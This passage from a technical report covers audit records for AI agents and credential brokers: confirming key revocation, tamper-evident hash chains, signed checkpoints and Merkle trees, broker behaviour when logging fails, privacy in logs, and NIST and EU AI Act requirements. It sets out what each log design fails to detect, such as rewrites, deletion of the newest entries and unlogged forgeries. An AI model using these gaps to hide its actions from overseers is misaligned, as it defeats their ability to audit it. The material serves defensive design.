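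The record of a revocation usually shows only that someone ordered it. When an administrator ends AWS sessions with a rule that denies access to those issued before a set time, CloudTrail logs a change to the role's permissions. The entry doesn't list the affected keys or show when each server began to enforce the rule. In Leon's tests of Google API keys, the last successful request typically came about 16 minutes after the key was deleted.

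Records of use can narrow down when a key stopped working, but they can't establish the exact time. The storage service last accepted the release agent's key at 10:04:03 and first refused it at 10:04:05, but another server might still have accepted it at 10:05. If the agent had stopped by itself at 10:03, the log would contain no later requests, so it would look the same whether the revocation took one second or 20 minutes.

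The best evidence that a revocation took effect would be a signed confirmation from each group of servers, with the time it began refusing the credential. The broker could then list the groups that hadn't replied. Cloud customers generally can't get such confirmations. The nearest substitute is a record of the results of harmless test requests sent with the revoked credential, although these cover only a sample of the servers.

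A built-in deadline can also serve as evidence. The revocation counter in *Sovereign Execution Broker* expires after five seconds, so an operator can calculate when the last broker must have stopped accepting an old approval, even if that broker has lost its connection and can't report. The calculation doesn't cover keys that the broker had already issued.

### Making changes to the log detectable

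An intruder who controls an agent or a broker has good reason to edit the log. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect changes, but do not specify a method.

One method uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also covers the previous fingerprint. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the entries and H is the hash function, the log stores:

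h₁ = H(r₁)  
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. If an intruder deletes the fourth entry, which records the revocation, the fifth hash no longer matches, because the program calculated it from the fourth. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. But an intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every later hash. Deleting only the newest entries is even easier, since the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

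Signed checkpoints protect older entries from both attacks. At regular intervals, the log's operator signs the number of entries, the latest hash and the time, and stores a copy where an intruder on the log server can't change it. Any later version of the log has to reproduce that hash. Similarly, AWS CloudTrail signs a file every hour containing the hashes of the log files it has delivered, and each signed file refers to the previous one. If entries arrive evenly, they are unprotected for an average of 30 minutes with hourly checkpoints, or 30 seconds with a checkpoint every minute.

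To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to process all the entries between it and the next checkpoint, including those about other people. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. To prove that the third of eight entries is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines these with the hash of entry 3 and should get the signed root. For a day's 5.76 million records, the proof would need at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

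Public logs of website certificates use Merkle trees. The logs' main remaining weakness is that an operator can keep two trees and show an auditor the one without an embarrassing entry. Both trees have valid signatures, so the deception is detected only if people who received different roots compare them. Independent witnesses can do this by countersigning only roots that don't conflict with earlier ones.

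| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on each record | A changed record | A deleted record |
| Hash chain | A change or deletion in the middle | A complete rewrite, or deletion of the newest entries |
| Signed checkpoints stored elsewhere | A rewrite of older entries | Recent changes, or two versions signed by one operator |
| Merkle tree with independent witnesses | A rewrite of older entries, or two conflicting versions | Recent changes, false entries and events that nobody logged |

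*Sovereign Execution Broker* signs each record, but the database tables in the paper don't link one record to the next. If someone deleted a row, the remaining signatures would still be valid. The paper assumes that the ledger is append-only, so an operator has to enforce that separately.

None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody logged. For example, an identity document forged with the broker's stolen key never appears in the broker's log, so an investigator can find it only by comparing that log with another system's records. The shop could check every day for credentials that a service accepted but the broker has no record of issuing. The same comparison can also identify permissions that the broker keeps granting but no agent uses, which are probably unnecessary.

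A service can also refuse any credential that lacks proof of logging. Chrome does this for website certificates by requiring signed promises from public logs to record them. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, a check inside Kubernetes rejects any change that doesn't carry an identifier matching an entry in the broker's ledger. A forger would then have to leave a record for the forgery to work. But the service also comes to depend on the ledger, or at least on signed receipts from it.

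### When the broker can't write its log

When a broker's log fails, the broker must either refuse requests or grant access without recording it. Once an operator has enabled audit logging, Vault refuses requests unless it can write them to at least one log destination. Breaking the log therefore doesn't let an intruder obtain secrets without a record, but anyone who can fill the log's disk can stop every workload from getting new credentials.

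Vault's rule also applies to an operator's request to revoke access, so during a logging failure the operator might have to delete a suspicious account directly in the database. A safer broker would stop issuing credentials but continue to revoke them, and would record the revocations in a temporary local file.

If the broker keeps issuing credentials while the log is unavailable, workloads keep running, but an intruder may then start by disabling the log. Operators can make this choice arise less often by sending records to two independent destinations. They can also let the broker renew low-risk credentials while it holds the records in a limited local queue, but have it refuse new access to payments or administrator roles. If each queued record has a sequence number, an auditor can at least see how many went missing in a crash.

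The broker should also make an entry before it acts. Vault logs each request when it arrives and again when it responds. If the second entry fails, the database account may already exist even though nobody received the password. The operator can use the first entry to work out where to look. After a crash, the broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* uses an identifier derived from the certificate to check with the cloud service whether the change took place, and records the result. If a service doesn't support such queries, the outcome of the change may remain unknown.

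### Secrets, privacy and retention

A log shouldn't contain working tokens, but investigators need to be able to search it for a leaked one. Vault replaces sensitive values with hashes calculated using a secret key. An operator who finds a leaked token can have Vault calculate its hash, then search the log for that hash. The secret key matters most for values that are easy to guess. Without it, someone who stole a log containing hashed seven-digit customer numbers could hash all ten million possibilities in seconds and recover every number.

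Personal information is harder to remove because it is often the evidence. To show that the sales agent read only the records it needed, the shop has to keep a list of the customers whose records the agent read. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may include the user's task, the agent's reasoning and the personal data it retrieved, which makes the log worth stealing. They suggest encrypting selected fields, allowing access only for particular purposes and managing how long records are kept. They also suggest keeping full details of where information came from only for high-risk actions, and summaries for the rest.

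Tamper-evident logs can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by encrypting each customer's details with a separate key and chaining only the encrypted version. When it must delete a customer's data, the shop destroys that customer's key. The details become unreadable, but an auditor can still check the chain.

An investigator can follow a delegation chain only as far back as the log with the shortest retention period. CloudTrail's free event history covers 90 days and doesn't include S3 uploads, so a broker's two-year archive would often lead to a service with no matching records. An investigation may need records older than 90 days. The Drift intruders, for example, were in Salesloft's GitHub account months before the thefts. A company could reasonably keep small issuance records for several years and delete detailed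 request contents much sooner.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST has asked for advice on these records but has not yet produced its planned guide. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to connect those actions to human authorization. The question about intent may have no good answer, because an agent can only log a statement of intent that its model generates, and protecting that statement from later changes doesn't make it true.

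The paper proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) on agents used inside companies, which would produce a practice guide. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Comments closed on 2 April. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a draft project description as an expected step.

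NIST has begun a series of blog posts and promises an online resource hub and further publications. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on preventing attackers from obtaining identity and access tokens.

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime so their operation can be traced. Surapani and colleagues note that writers on agent security often confuse Article 12 with Article 13, which covers transparency. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

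The shop's release agent almost certainly isn't high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants probably is, because employment is one of the fields the Act lists. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

The EU AI Act doesn't require a credential broker or any particular log design. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a broker's records could help a company demonstrate traceability, but the company would also need records of how the system reached its results.

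The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to high-risk systems in the listed fields from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies can confirm the dates in the current consolidated text.
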